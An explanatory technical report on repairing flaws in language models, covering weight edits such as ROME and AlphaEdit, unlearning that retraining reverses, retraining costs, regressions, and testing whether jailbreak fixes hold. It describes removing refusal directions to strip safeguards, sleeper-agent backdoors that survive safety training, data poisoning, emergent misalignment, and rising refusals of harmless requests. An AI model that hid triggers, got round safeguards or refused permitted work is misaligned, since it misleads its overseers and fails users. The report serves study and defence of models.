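The update is a "rank-one" matrix, which means it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. In GPT-2 XL it can change every one of the roughly 10 million weights in *W*, but the column and row contain only about 8,000 numbers. A developer could send them to customers as a small file, and anyone could undo the edit by subtracting the update. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that the rank-one pattern can also help an inspector identify which layer someone has edited. But a reviewer can't tell from those 8,000 numbers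 which other answers will change.

### Why other answers change

A memory with two-number keys shows how side effects arise. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, so every key initially returns itself. The editor wants the key *k*\* = (1, 0) to return *v*\* = (1, 1). The gap is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1), and the denominator is 1. The update adds 1 to the lower-left entry of *W*, so the rows of *W*′ are (1, 0) and (1, 1).

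The edit succeeds, because (1, 0) now returns (1, 1). But an unrelated key, (0.6, 0.8), now returns (0.6, 1.4) instead of (0.6, 0.8). In general, the output for any key *k* moves by the gap multiplied by

(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

This multiplier is 1 for the edited key, 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8) and 0 for (0, 1), which is at right angles to the edited key. An edit to one subject therefore partly applies to other subjects with overlapping keys.

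The matrix *C* reduces this damage for common keys. Suppose the layer receives *u* = (0.6, 0.8) so often that *C* is the identity plus 9*uu*ᵀ. The multiplier for *u* falls from 0.6 to about 0.09, and its output becomes (0.6, 0.89), close to the original. But the key (0, 1), which the first version of the edit did not change, now returns about (0, 0.36). The damage has moved from a common key to a rare one, where a regression test built from typical questions is less likely to find it.

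ROME did well in its first tests. Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL, each inserting a false statement. The model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one almost every time, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the question. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was still more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer also inserted the statements, but the true answer for similar subjects was then more probable only 40.4% of the time.

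Each edit works in only one direction. An edit that changes where the model places the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when someone asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer takes a second edit. ROME inserts only one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues intended it as a tool for studying how models store facts.

### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

A developer with thousands of corrections needs to make them together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT for this purpose. It puts all the new keys in a matrix *K*₁ and all the gaps in a matrix *R*, and changes *W* by

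*RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

*C*₀ is *C* multiplied by a number that sets how much old memories count relative to new ones. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference is that ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights).

After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the corrected answer 96.7% of the time. Its accuracy on unrelated facts was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before editing. When Meng and colleagues instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, the model gave the corrected answer 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts was 0.9%.

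But corrections usually arrive over months, and MEMIT works less well when edits are made one after another. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports a test of 2,000 successive MEMIT edits on GPT-J. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell continuously, although the model forgot just over a third as many of its earlier edits as it did with ROME.

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to protect old facts completely. They use 100,000 Wikipedia facts to estimate *K*₀, the keys whose outputs must stay the same, then restrict each edit to directions orthogonal to those keys, known as their null space. If Δ is the change to *W* and Δ*K*₀ = 0, then (*W* + Δ)*K*₀ = *WK*₀, so every protected key returns exactly what it did before.

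In the two-number example, protecting (0.6, 0.8) leaves only one free direction, (0.8, −0.6). Without the small extra term that AlphaEdit uses to keep edits stable, the rows of *W*′ become (1, 0) and (1, 0.25). The edited key returns (1, 1) as intended, and the protected key returns exactly (0.6, 0.8). But (0, 1), which was not protected, now returns (0, 0.25). A second edit would have no free direction left, because the protected and edited keys together use up both dimensions.

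Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many edits, but they rarely have a direction that no key uses. AlphaEdit, the method from Fang and colleagues, therefore treats directions that the keys use very weakly as free, so its protection is approximate. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one 98.9% of the time with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT.

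Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the main AlphaEdit results in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* and then continued editing the model's weights. The table gives their figures for Llama 3 8B.

| Edits | New answer beats old | Same, question reworded | True answer still ahead for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% |
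| 10,000 | 69.4% | 60.8% | 52.9% |

The test compares only two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Even at 2,000 edits, where the method works as claimed, about a fifth of the similar subjects had changed for the worse. The partial recovery at 10,000 edits is unexplained. GPT-J recovered almost completely, and Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether the recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation.

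The edits also damaged abilities unrelated to the corrected facts. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on a broad knowledge test, and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on yes-or-no reading questions. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became much worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sound dangerous. Developers who correct facts this way therefore need to retest the model's safety behaviour too.

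Whether AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's design. It worked on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that Gemma 2 fails because it rescales the layer's output after the edited matrix, which breaks the assumption that the edit simply adds to what follows.

### Results under realistic testing

Most of these scores measure whether a model prefers one given answer to another, which is much easier than answering a question. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether edited models could answer questions they had previously got wrong, using six editing methods and 19,249 questions drawn from three existing collections. Success rates in earlier tests were about 96%. In this test, the average success rate on Llama 2 7B was 38.5% when each edit was made on a fresh copy of the model.

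Two features of the older tests explain most of the gap. First, the tests supplied the correct answer word by word. If the answer was "Horacio Coppola", the model received "Horacio" before it had to produce the next word, even if its own first word would have been wrong. Second, the tests cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so an edited model could name Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen correctly, then repeat his name over and over, and still pass. In a trial on Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 95.4% with the cut-off and 47.8% when the output ran until the model ended it.

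The 38.5% average includes one method that scored only 1.2%, so it understates how well the better methods performed. ROME scored 58.5%, and a restrained form of fine-tuning scored 61.1%. Single edits had only minor side effects. But after 1,000 successive edits, the methods other than fine-tuning averaged 9.3%. Fine-tuning still averaged 40.5%, though it preserved at most about a fifth of the answers to unrelated questions.

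An edit can also change a fact without changing what follows from it. A model edited to name a company's new chief executive may still give the predecessor's birthplace when asked where the chief executive was born. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B after a long series of AlphaEdit corrections. The model gave the corrected answer 69% of the time, but correctly answered only 9% of the questions that depended on it.

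An edited reasoning model may also recall the outdated fact while working through a question and reason its way back to the old answer. In a reasoning model from DeepSeek, separate ROME edits produced the corrected answer 36% of the time. After 100 successive ROME edits, the model's accuracy on mathematics problems was close to zero. AlphaEdit barely reduced that accuracy, so the collapse is not inevitable.

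Ren and colleagues propose that edits cause this damage by adding small amounts in directions where the model's activations normally carry extremely weak signals. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest direction was over 100 million times stronger than the weakest. Even a small addition in a weak direction can far exceed the usual signal there, and later layers then process the distorted result. The researchers regard this as a hypothesis that further experiments could refute.

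They also compared the edits with a method that leaves the weights alone. It stores each correction as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt when a question arrives. On the DeepSeek model, this method gave the corrected answer 85% of the time for single corrections and answered 42% of the dependent questions, compared with 18% for ROME. It beat every weight edit they tested, but it makes each answer slower, while an edited model runs at its original speed.

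### Unlearning and the retraining test

Unlearning instead aims to remove something a model has learned. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes two standards. Exact unlearning produces a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data, but this takes too much computation for large language models. Approximate unlearning allows some difference and is harder to verify, because a model that no longer states a fact may still contain it.

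One common method trains the model to do worse on the unwanted text while still doing well on everything else. It minimises −*L*<sub>forget</sub> + α*L*<sub>retain</sub>, where each *L* measures prediction error on one set of texts and α sets how much the second term counts. Another method, called RMU, disturbs the model's activations on dangerous text and preserves them on other text.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposed a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model is meant to forget whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If *Y* is the correct answer and *U*(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning, the fact is gone only if the mutual information *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) is zero, meaning that knowing the weights doesn't help in guessing the answer.

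Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They took sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They divided each set into five parts of 157 facts, retrained the model on four parts, and tested it on the fifth. If unlearning had erased the facts in the fifth part, retraining on the other four should not bring them back.

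Researchers tested three unlearning methods on facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, with settings that kept the loss of other knowledge within 5%. Retraining brought the facts back, which suggests the methods had mostly hidden them. The unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. If the original scored 80%, for example, the unlearned model would score at least 70%.

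The result was different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had recently taught the model, with recovery rates below 35% for two of the three methods. Researchers who test unlearning on newly taught facts may therefore overestimate how well it removes older ones. Deeb and Roger's test can show that a fact is still present but can't prove that one is gone, and it doesn't suit skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

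Later work supports the main finding. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could read "forgotten" answers from a model's activations even when the model no longer gave them. Fine-tuning for 75 steps on a small part of the removed material also brought much of it back. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites evidence that even harmless fine-tuning for another purpose can restore behaviour that seemed gone, so a customer could undo the repair without knowing it.

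*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests that retraining easily reverses standard unlearning methods because they mainly alter the strongest patterns in a model's activations, which are easy to restore. Changes to weaker patterns lasted better. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) describes another improvement, which changes how each training step adjusts a whole matrix of weights. With the best version of this method, retraining on a tenth of the removed data recovered little more than the same retraining taught a model that had never seen the data.

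*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a model's accuracy on questions about biology relevant to weapons, where guessing would score 25%. Standard unlearning cut its accuracy to 26%, but retraining on only 60 samples raised it to 63%. With a hardened version of the method, the same retraining raised it to only 36%. This is an improvement, but retraining on 60 samples is a small attack. The samples also came from the material being removed, so some of the rise in accuracy may be new learning, a possibility that Deeb and Roger's design avoids.

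*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) provides the best evidence that developers can remove an ability from an existing model. Training a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted material still left the ability easy to restore, so producing the right outputs doesn't guarantee that the ability is gone from the weights. But a new model that started with random weights and was trained to imitate an unlearned one learned the wanted behaviour without the hidden ability.

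UNDO, the method built on this finding, copies the unlearned model, partly scrambles the copy's weights with noise, and trains the copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting produced a model that resisted retraining as well as one built from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computing that such a rebuild would need, which is still far more work than a patch. *DETER* finds that suppressing knowledge during pretraining also lasts longer than removing it afterwards.

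### Removing or steering a direction

Some dispositions correspond to a direction in a model's activations. One example is the "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI researchers weakened in 2025. If *d* is a direction of length 1 and *a* is the current activations, a developer can remove the disposition's signal by replacing *a* with *a* − (*a*·*d*)*d*. Steering instead subtracts a chosen multiple of *d*, so the developer can adjust the strength while the model runs. To make the removal permanent, a developer can replace each matrix *W* that feeds into these activations with (*I* − *dd*ᵀ)*W*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

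Removing a direction suits a disposition better than ROME does, because it can affect every conversation where the direction appears. But, as with the two-number memory, it also damages anything that overlaps with the direction. If *d* is (0.6, 0.8) and a harmless concept is represented by (1, 0), removal changes the concept to (0.64, −0.48), which is shorter and points elsewhere.

The direction may also serve a purpose the developer wants to keep. For example, if a developer always suppressed the refusal feature that Goel and colleagues studied, the model might also stop refusing dangerous requests. People who download open-weight models can use the same operation to remove safeguards deliberately.

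*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* lists current approaches to unlearning, including methods that redirect activations or reduce "persona vectors" (directions associated with a character trait). Like other unlearning methods, these may suppress a disposition without removing it. Weakening a direction can be enough to mitigate a flaw, but it doesn't establish that the cause is gone.

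### Which flaws suit an edit

A wrong fact about one subject is the best candidate for a weight edit, because it has a recognisable key and a single correct answer. The developer can test reworded questions, similar subjects and a few consequences in an afternoon. But supplying the correction as text is usually more reliable, so an edit makes most sense when the delay this adds matters or the model runs where it can't look anything up. A developer who expects a steady stream of corrections should keep the original weights and avoid stacking thousands of edits.

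Larger units of knowledge are already difficult to edit. Ren and colleagues found that most weight edits did badly on events involving several people, places and dates, even when they changed one event at a time. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements by taking the key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action. Each edit is tied to a particular action, so changing a general moral outlook would require a separate edit for every action it covers.

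Unlearning is suited to dangerous knowledge, though much of that knowledge will probably remain hidden in the weights. It may still be worthwhile on a hosted service, where users can't freely retrain the model to recover the knowledge. But Deeb and Roger note that people have recovered knowledge from RMU models with hand-written jailbreaks, without changing the weights, so the developer still needs filters.

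ROME and its successors are poorly suited to editing a broad disposition such as sycophancy. Sycophancy has no single subject, so its keys would cover most of the inputs the layer handles. AlphaEdit requires directions that other knowledge doesn't use, and there may be none for a disposition this widespread. Steering can weaken sycophancy, but teaching the model when to agree and when to object takes further training.

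## Retraining, its cost and what it breaks

Correcting a habit that runs through most of a model's answers, such as sycophancy, usually takes further training. A developer can run a short fine-tune on corrected examples, train the model to resist attacks, repeat all of post-training, or pretrain a new model. The larger options can fix flaws that the smaller ones miss, but they cost more and change more of the behavior that already worked.

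### From a short fine-tune to a new model

A short fine-tune starts from the released weights. Staff collect prompts that trigger the flaw, write the answers the model should have given, and train the model on those pairs. This works best when the model already has the right ability but uses it wrongly.

The computing needed for retraining is cheap, and most of the expense is labor. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Suppose a model uses 200 billion weights per token, and the developer has 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each. One pass over them takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁶) = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about four hours, or around $8 at $2 an hour. Even if overheads multiplied that by a thousand, the labor would still cost more. At ten minutes per example, writing and checking 10,000 answers takes nearly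 1,700 hours, or most of a year for one person.

Adversarial training adds a search for failures. People or automated tools look for prompts that defeat the current model, the developer trains on good answers to them, and the search begins again on the updated model. Ideally, the developer would find the weights *w* that minimise the average, over many requests *x*, of

max<sub>*v* ∈ *V*(*x*)</sub> *L*(*w*, *v*).

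Here *V*(*x*) contains every way of disguising the request, and *L* measures how far the model's answer is from the right one. Nobody can try every disguise, so in practice the maximum is the worst case the search found. The model may remain vulnerable to any disguise the search missed.

Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, a third of what training takes. Trying 100 disguises for each example therefore takes about 33 times as much computing as training on it. For the 10,000 examples above, the computing still costs under $300, though finding good attacks also takes skilled people.

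To repeat post-training, the developer goes back to the pretrained weights and reruns every later stage with the cause of the flaw corrected. This requires all the original instructions, ratings and reinforcement-learning tasks. It can fix a flaw caused by a badly weighted reward signal, such as the one in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but it leaves in place whatever the model learned in pretraining.

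Developers can confidently remove the effects of particular pretraining documents only by running pretraining again, but this brings new uncertainty. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that developers can use pretraining loss, the error in predicting text, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But that measure doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns to be honest and harmless, so developers can predict the new model's strength better than its flaws.

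### The price of 10²⁶ operations

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a useful benchmark for a large model. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 58 days on 50,000 chips. It costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour and $278 million at $4.

Many leading models cost less than this. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some considerably fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, backslashN notes that the figure includes post-training, and one reply points out that the disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.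 A run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $42 million at the lower price.

A company of Anthropic's size can afford that. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day, according to Josh You of the research group Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost little more than the company spends in a day, so the price of computing alone doesn't explain why large developers don't retrain a model for every serious flaw.

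The other drawbacks of retraining are harder to reduce. The training run occupies chips that could serve customers or train a better model, and the flawed model stays in use until the run ends. Staff must then test the whole new model. Earlier repairs also stop working, because a probe that reads activations, a learned prefix or a weight edit depends on the weights it was built for. The developer has to build these repairs again.

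The table compares the options. The times are rough estimates for a large developer.

| Option | Data needed | Time | Main cost | Flaws it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tune | Dozens to thousands of corrected examples | Hours to days | Writing and checking answers | Misuse of an ability the model already has |
| Adversarial training | Fresh attacks on each version, with good answers | Days to weeks | Skilled attackers | Kinds of attack the search finds |
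| Repeat of post-training | All instructions, ratings and tasks, with the cause corrected | Weeks to months | Computing, staff and full retesting | Habits from bad examples or reward signals |
| New pretraining run | A corrected text collection, plus everything for post-training | Months | Up to $139 million or more in computing, and delay | Knowledge and hidden triggers from the original text |

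A business that has fine-tuned another company's model usually has only the first two options, because it lacks the data for the others.

### Why a correction changes other answers

A model uses the same weights for many abilities, so training on one can damage another. The gradient formula that links flaws to training documents also predicts this damage. A correction makes another answer worse when the gradients for the two point in partly opposite directions.

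Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the error being corrected is (1, 0), and the gradient of the error on another ability is (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product of the gradients is −0.6. A small gradient step to correct the first error changes only the first weight, but the other ability also depends on that weight, so its error rises by 0.6 units for each unit the first error falls.

When a model loses an old ability while learning from new data, researchers call it forgetting. *FlipGuard* (2024) distinguishes this from update regression, in which the new model does worse on cases within the same task it was meant to improve. The usual protection against both is to mix old examples into the new training. Another is to penalise the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, by minimising

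*L*<sub>fix</sub>(*w*) + β KL(π<sub>old</sub> ‖ π<sub>*w*</sub>),

where the KL term compares the two models on a chosen set of prompts. If β is too large, the flaw survives. If it is too small, other behaviour drifts. Both methods mainly protect the kinds of prompts that the developer includes.

When software maintainers change a function, they can look for side effects in the code that uses it. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) explains that developers can't apply traditional regression testing to neural networks, because they can't divide a network into parts with separate roles. It describes checking updates for regressions as "a long and painful engineering process" that often overshadows the new model's benefits.

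### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as

Pr(new model wrong | old model right).

*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) used an earlier definition that divides the same flips by all cases instead, which gives a lower figure. Published rates can be compared only if they use the same definition.

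Suppose a service answers a million questions, and an update raises its accuracy from 80% to 85%. The old model got 800,000 right. If the new model gets 5% of those wrong, users see 40,000 new errors, while 90,000 old errors are corrected, for a net gain of 50,000 correct answers. The flip rate is 5% by the first definition, as a share of the answers the old model got right, and 4% by the second, as a share of all answers.

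The two accuracy figures alone would not show this, because the same rise from 80% to 85% could come with no negative flips or with as many as 150,000. They also don't show how widely the new errors are spread. If a customer depends on 20 different requests that all worked before, and each has an independent 5% chance of flipping, the chance that at least one breaks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though the new model is better on average.

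Sheng and Lu measured flips in real updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The old models had solved 43 to 125 of the compared problems from HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and each updated model failed 10 to 17 of those, a flip rate of at least 8% in every update. On a second programming set, the old models had solved 121 to 296 problems, and each updated model failed 17 to 40 of them. These models are small, so the rates may be lower for current commercial ones.

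One flip occurred when Alibaba updated Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. The problem was to calculate a teacher's weekly income from five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students each paying $15 per class. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated $7,425 for the week's 33 classes. Qwen3 answered $2,925, the income from 13 classes, as if the teacher worked only one weekday and Saturday.

Sheng and Lu made both models choose the most likely token each time, so random sampling could not cause flips. In ordinary use, sampling can cause flips even between identical models. If each answers a question correctly 80% of the time, 16% of comparisons will show a negative flip, with the first model right and the second wrong. Developers can measure this background rate by comparing the old model with itself.

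*MUSCLE* (2024) reports more flips when the new model's overall gain was small, and flip rates above 60% in some updates. The highest rates need careful interpretation because tasks such as summarising conversations use a continuous score, so even a slight fall can count as a flip.

Developers can reduce flips by training the new model to imitate the old one or by combining the predictions of several models, as *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises. Imitation can copy the flaw along with the good answers unless the developer leaves out the flawed cases. Combining models requires more computation for each answer. Sheng and Lu also tried sending risky questions back to the old model, but they present this only as a proof of concept because no single way of identifying those questions worked best for every task or update.

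### What safety training costs in ability

Safety training can cause a flip in which the model starts refusing a harmless request it used to answer. This barely changes average scores. Suppose 2% of a service's requests are harmless but sound dangerous, and the refusal rate for those rises from 5% to 25%. The share of all requests that the service answers falls by only 0.4 percentage points, but for a security company that sends only requests of this kind, it falls from 95% to 75%.

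Measuring how much safety training harms a model's usefulness requires scores for the same model with and without that training, which developers of commercial models seldom publish. The evidence from experiments is limited and mixed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a badly behaved version of GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was then about the same as the original model's. That result is reassuring about one ability, but the test doesn't measure programming skill or excessive refusals.

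Harmless training data can also damage a model, so developers can't assume a fine-tune is safe just because every example in it is harmless. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes preliminary experiments in which GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and gave some harmful answers after only 5 to 10 steps of training on benign, human-written data. An internal version without the usual safety training already recommended suicide to users unprompted, and training on benign data made this worse.

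### When a small correction works

Training can fix some flaws quickly. OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which led to a spread of malicious answers known as emergent misalignment. They then trained the model on secure code, and after 35 steps and about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers on their main test were misaligned, a single ambiguous case.

Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%, though it had nothing to do with programming. But the model trained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code afterwards than the one trained on health advice. Examples from the original subject seem to have reversed more of the bad training, while the health advice mainly stopped it from spreading to other subjects.

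*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* warns against applying this result to all misbehaviour. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The flaw also came from a short, recent fine-tune, and a habit that developed throughout a model's training could be much harder to reverse.

### When training hides a flaw

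Dubiński and colleagues repeated this kind of repair and added a different test. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on the 10,000 good examples, and asked it eight general questions 100 times each. Misaligned answers almost disappeared. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the bad training data, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt.

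The repair greatly reduced the flaw, even with the coding prompt. Across three trained copies, 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers in 2,400, compared with about one without the prompt. But the ordinary test revealed almost none of the remaining flaw, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the coding prompt.

The effect was much stronger when good and bad examples were in the same training set. With 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the ordinary test, but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. Another experiment used 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% ordinary recipes. The model behaved well when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned a fishing trip instead.

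A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training data that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model connects the behaviour with the instruction and avoids it when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that had led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler in 31% of answers to a trigger prompt. In most of the new models, the rate was 1% or less without the instruction and nearly 100% with it. Some also identified as Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters, which is the opposite request in similar words.

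Earlier work had raised the same concern about deliberately planted flaws. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how, in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that misbehaved only after a hidden trigger. The behaviour could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human ratings and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safer than they were.

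Adding good data can create a hidden flaw that the bad data alone would not. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from a model told to answer in German, although the examples contained no German. All the prompts mentioned the name Michael, and the trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind without that name, it answered in German 72% of the time when a user mentioned Michael, and never to the other prompts. Longer training on the original examples alone did not produce the effect.

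Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the bad examples, the task and the name always appear together, so training can't separate their effects and mostly connects the trait with the task. Clean examples of the same task show that the task isn't responsible, which leaves the name. The predicted strength of the trait is

1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *qn*<sub>c</sub>)),

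where *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar their tasks are. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists connecting the trait with the task and with the name. With illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while unrelated examples leave it at 3%.

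The same pattern appeared with harmful behaviour. A model trained on examples of cheating, together with an instruction to care only about passing the test, gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when it was given that instruction again. The rate was 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of the training data. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed close to that of the model without this training.

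These experiments used small models and purpose-built data, and Clarke and colleagues have not tested full fine-tuning of larger models. Other studies they cite found that clean data can also weaken the effect of bad data. Still, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of training data separately and finds it harmless can't conclude that it will stay harmless in the full training set. Internal measurements may catch some hidden problems. In OpenAI's experiments, the "toxic persona" feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the behavioural tests detected nothing at that level.

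### Flaws passed on to later models

Developers often train a new model partly on answers written by an older one, so a flaw can outlast the model it first appeared in. If the older model flatters users, the new one will learn to do the same from its answers. Filtering out the flattering answers should help, but the new model can still pick up some traits from answers that show no sign of them.

Researchers call this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiments, published in 2025. A teacher model, told to be obsessed with cats, continued sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats, although the data never mentioned them. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) attributes the effect to statistical signals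 that the trait leaves in the teacher's output, and finds that the student may also pick up related traits.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* links it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Clarke and colleagues also saw their version of the effect with full fine-tuning, but in most of those runs it faded as training continued. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results can't show whether the effect depends on LoRA.

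Hidden transfer also requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, so the risk is greatest when a developer repairs a model by returning to its pretrained weights and repeating post-training with answers from the flawed version. A new model with different starting weights should avoid hidden transfer, though it will still learn any flaw that is visible in the answers. Clarke and colleagues cite evidence that hidden transfer can carry triggers and a tendency to hack as well as harmless preferences. Developers therefore need to record which model wrote each part of their training data, so that when someone reports a flaw they can find the affected data and the models trained on it.

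## Testing whether a fix holds, and why jailbreaks return

When Django's maintainers parameterise a query and the reporter's proof of concept stops working, the change also blocks every other attempt to inject SQL through that value. A retrained model's refusal of the reported prompt is much weaker evidence of a repair, because the training may have taught it to refuse that wording and little else.

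While preparing GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026, OpenAI made one repair that looks complete by this measure. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for those models, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found let an attacker complete 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks despite all the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family. After OpenAI added mitigations, the figure fell to 0%. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate those too, but AISI still expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

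### Four tests for one repair

Repeating the reported prompt is one of four tests a developer needs, because a repair can pass any one of them and fail another.

| Test | What the developer does | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | Repeats the reported prompt many times on the repaired system | Every other wording |
| Unseen variants | Tries versions of the jailbreak that played no part in the repair | Attacks designed around the repair |
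| Informed adversary | Tells skilled attackers how the repair works and gives them time | Attacks they did not find |
| Harmless requests | Reruns ordinary requests, especially ones that resemble forbidden ones | Uses missing from the test set |

A variant that only rewords a training example is hardly new, so the developer should keep whole jailbreak strategies out of training and use them for testing. Peng and colleagues' rapid-response classifier was far less effective once they altered a familiar strategy.

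Tests built from known attacks also become less useful over time. On one set of prompt injections hidden in material from connected services, GPT-5.1 scored 0.649 out of 1, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 1.000, so that set can no longer show whether one is safer than the other. On a stronger set, aimed at web search and other tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.910. In August OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to invent new attacks.

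Someone testing a fix should know more about it than a real attacker is likely to know at first, because real attackers learn by probing. OpenAI let outside testers of GPT-5.6 read its safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately which messages its classifiers had flagged. AISI also received the exact wording of the policy the monitor enforced.

OpenAI's biology results show the value of testing harmless requests. The table gives the share of difficult test prompts that each model handled acceptably without the surrounding classifiers.

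| Model | Severe misuse | Dual-use requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

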